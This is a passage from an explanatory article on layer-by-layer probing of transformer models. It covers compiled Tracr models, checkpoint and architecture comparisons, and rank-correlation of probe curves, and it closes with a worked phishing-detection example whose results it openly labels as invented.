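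We can predict the profiles from the program without running an experiment. A probe for whether a token is "x" would score 100% at every layer, because the embedding already identifies the token. Its profile would therefore not show that the first MLP computes this variable. A probe for the fraction would do better than chance from the start, since a token's own identity affects the fraction, but it could be exact only after the second attention layer. It would then stay exact, because Tracr reserves separate coordinates for each variable, so its profile could show where the model computes the fraction.

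Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to test probes, but in their own experiments they studied how models compress many variables into fewer dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used four Tracr models to test a method for finding the attention components that carry out the model's task, and the method identified them perfectly. No published study seems to have fitted probes to every layer of a compiled model and checked the curve against the layer that performs each step.

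Such a check would take little effort, but it would not be a demanding test. Tracr models have no normalisation layers and keep their variables separate, so they lack many of the features that distort profiles of real models. Compressing them makes them more realistic, but the program may then no longer describe exactly what the layers do. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a model that sorts numbers, it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched the original's. It seemed to have switched to a different way of encoding each number's target position.

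The closest existing checks use trained models and tasks with known steps. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained Transformers on artificial sentences from a grammar whose best possible prediction method is known. In a three-layer model, the best achievable loss for each of three stages could be recovered after the corresponding layer. This is encouraging, but knowing the best method doesn't tell us how a trained model implements it. When the grammar's tree structure varied between sentences, the model's internal organisation was very different. If a profile had not matched the expected order, we couldn't have told whether the probe was wrong or the model was using another method.

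*Inside the Loop* shows how much the implementation can vary. Its 32-layer Transformers, with separate weights for each layer, had to follow chains of up to four links. In one version, almost no links were decodable before layer 25, and then all four were. With an additional training loss, they became decodable from layer 10 or 16. The probes and architecture were the same, so the training must have caused the earlier onset.

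When a probe can't locate a computation, as with the letter "x", searching the model's weights may help. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) freezes the model and learns a mask that selects the part of a layer whose output best sorts inputs by a suspected variable. Researchers can then remove that part and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The paper found this method more faithful to the model's computation than linear or nonlinear probes.

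### Training checkpoints and changes to the architecture

A researcher can also probe the same model at several checkpoints during training. The texts and the architecture stay the same, so a hump that appears between two checkpoints must depend on what training changed. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* trained the same kind of probe on every layer of each checkpoint and recorded the onset layer and the share of layers with at least 60% accuracy. For one dataset, it also required the probes to beat a classifier based on word counts by 10 percentage points.

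Checkpoint comparisons don't rule out every measurement artefact. Training can change the length of the activation vectors, and those probes were trained by gradient descent for a fixed 50 passes over the data, so longer vectors could have helped them learn faster. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probes would remove this concern. When a concept becomes decodable can also depend on the examples used to test it. In the same paper, two sets of moral sentences became decodable 4,000 training steps apart with the same model and probing procedure.

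Changing the architecture is useful when other conditions stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) probed seven 18-layer models that differed in how they combine information across tokens. One used full attention, three used attention limited to the nearest 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three used other mechanisms, including Mamba-2. Probe accuracy typically peaked at intermediate layers and then declined, which suggests that full attention isn't necessary for a mid-depth hump. But the seven models also shared a probe and a set of examples, so we can't tell from their similarity whether the hump comes from the models. If one model had lacked the hump, it would have been easier to attribute the difference to that model's architecture.

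### Changing the instrument and comparing the curves

The opposite approach keeps the model fixed and changes how it is measured. Batra and colleagues found that models trained to produce sentence embeddings peaked near the last layer when the probe read the CLS token or the last token, but in an early layer when it averaged over tokens.

To compare whole curves, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two curves put the layers in the same order. If there are n layers and no ties,

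ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a layer's ranks on the two curves. Suppose two curves rank five layers 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 and 1, 4, 5, 3, 2, with 5 the highest score. Only two layers differ, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, used this measure in a study that recorded one person's brain activity during about 51 hours of reading. For each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a decoder to match the recording of each word to the model's vector for that word. One version used half a second of brain activity, and another also used the activity for earlier words. Scores are the percentage of words that appeared among the decoder's top ten guesses, minus the percentage expected by chance.

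They repeated every fit with five random seeds. The half-second decoder scored highest at layer 1 with four seeds and at layer 2 with the fifth, while the other decoder always scored highest at layer 2. Both curves declined steadily after their peaks. The average correlation between pairs of seeds was 0.95 for the half-second decoder and 0.97 for the other.

The second decoder also received each word's position in the text, which it could have used as a shortcut. To measure how much this helped, Marquardt and colleagues hid the brain recordings so that the decoder had to predict from position alone. Position alone gave a gain of 2.3 to 3.6 points at every layer after the embeddings, with no trend across depth. Subtracting this gain lowered the peak from 16.8 to 14.0 points and the last layer from 10.4 to 8.1, but left the profile's shape much the same, so the shortcut did not produce the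 decline after the peak.

High agreement between seeds shows that a curve is repeatable, but not that its shape comes from the language model. The seeds changed the decoder and the split between training and test text, while Llama stayed the same. A bias that affects every run, such as a fixed penalty that is too strong for the early layers, would also give highly correlated curves. Rank correlation will also be high between two curves that decline for different reasons, and it can be low between two nearly flat curves just because of noise. The largest difference between the curves is therefore worth reporting too.

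Changing the score gave a very different curve in the same study. Marquardt and colleagues measured how well the decoder recognised the passage, as well as whether it identified the word. For the half-second decoder, word identification fell from 11.8 points at layer 1 to 7.6 at the last layer, while passage recognition rose from 1.0 at layer 0 to 7.2 at the last. The two curves are compatible because a layer can contain less about the current word and more about the passage.

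When two probes peak at the same layer, one peak may be only weak support for the other. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens was 31.9% accurate at its best layer. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 88.0%. Both did best at layer 32, but the linear probe was so close to chance that its peak adds little support for the attention probe's. The attention probe reached only 28.2% when trained on random labels, so memorisation can't explain the difference in accuracy. Most of the advantage probably came from combining tokens.

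### Assessing a mid-depth hump

Suppose a researcher wants to detect phishing emails with a 32-block model. She averages each email's token vectors and trains a linear probe on every layer. Accuracy rises from 70% at layer 0 to 88% at layer 16, then falls to 76% at layer 32. The table lists five possible explanations for the hump and a way to test each.

| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
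| Computation: trained blocks make the property readable, and later blocks remove or re-encode it | Randomise the blocks but keep the embeddings, and probe earlier checkpoints | There is no hump with random blocks. It grows during training and survives the other tests. |
| Probe capacity: the probe suits the middle layers better or memorises more there | Use larger and smaller probes, more examples and arbitrary labels | The hump shrinks or moves, or arbitrary labels also produce one. |
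| Activation scale: the probe's penalty suits the vector lengths in the middle layers | Rescale all vectors to the same length and choose the penalty separately for each layer | The hump shrinks or moves. |
| Surface cues: the probe detects topic or style | Rewrite the emails so that both classes match, and probe other emails with the same differences in style | The rewritten emails produce no hump, but the other emails do. |
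| Ceiling: several layers are near the highest achievable score, so the peak is arbitrary | Use harder examples, or codelength instead of accuracy | Layers that seemed tied separate, and the peak may move. |

She runs four of the tests and gets these invented results:

| Measurement | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 80% | 88% | 83% | 76% |
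| Random blocks | 70% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 66% |
| Rescaled vectors | 70% | 80% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| Neural network probe | 71% | 83% | 90% | 89% | 87% |
| Rewritten emails | 51% | 63% | 76% | 71% | 65% |

The rise in accuracy up to layer 16 probably comes from the trained blocks. Randomising the blocks removes it, but rescaling or using a different probe does not. Rewriting the emails lowers accuracy at every layer, so surface cues were helping the probe, but accuracy still rises by 25 points.

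The fall after layer 16, by contrast, happens mostly because the information becomes harder for a linear probe to read. Rescaling reduces the fall from 12 points to 9, so activation scale accounts for a little of it. With the neural network probe the fall is only 3 points, so most of the information is still there at layer 32. With 1,000 test emails, each score has a standard error of one to two points, so she shouldn't make much of the 3-point fall. She can say that the trained blocks make phishing easiest to read linearly around the middle of the network, but she would need an erasure test to say that the model relies on this information there.

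Other results would have left the cause unclear. If the random blocks had produced the same hump, she could have ruled out training as the cause but not separated the architecture's effect from the probe's. If the neural network probe had given a flat curve, the early layers might have contained the distinction in nonlinear form, or the probe might have computed it from the words. If the hump had vanished for the rewritten emails, the original hump might have come from surface cues, or the rewriting might have removed the clearest examples of phishing.

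If a substitute model produced the same curve, the result would also be ambiguous, because both models might compute the property or respond to the same cues. If repeating the experiment with new seeds and new samples of emails moved the curve by 10 points or more, she would need more data before any of these tests could explain the hump.
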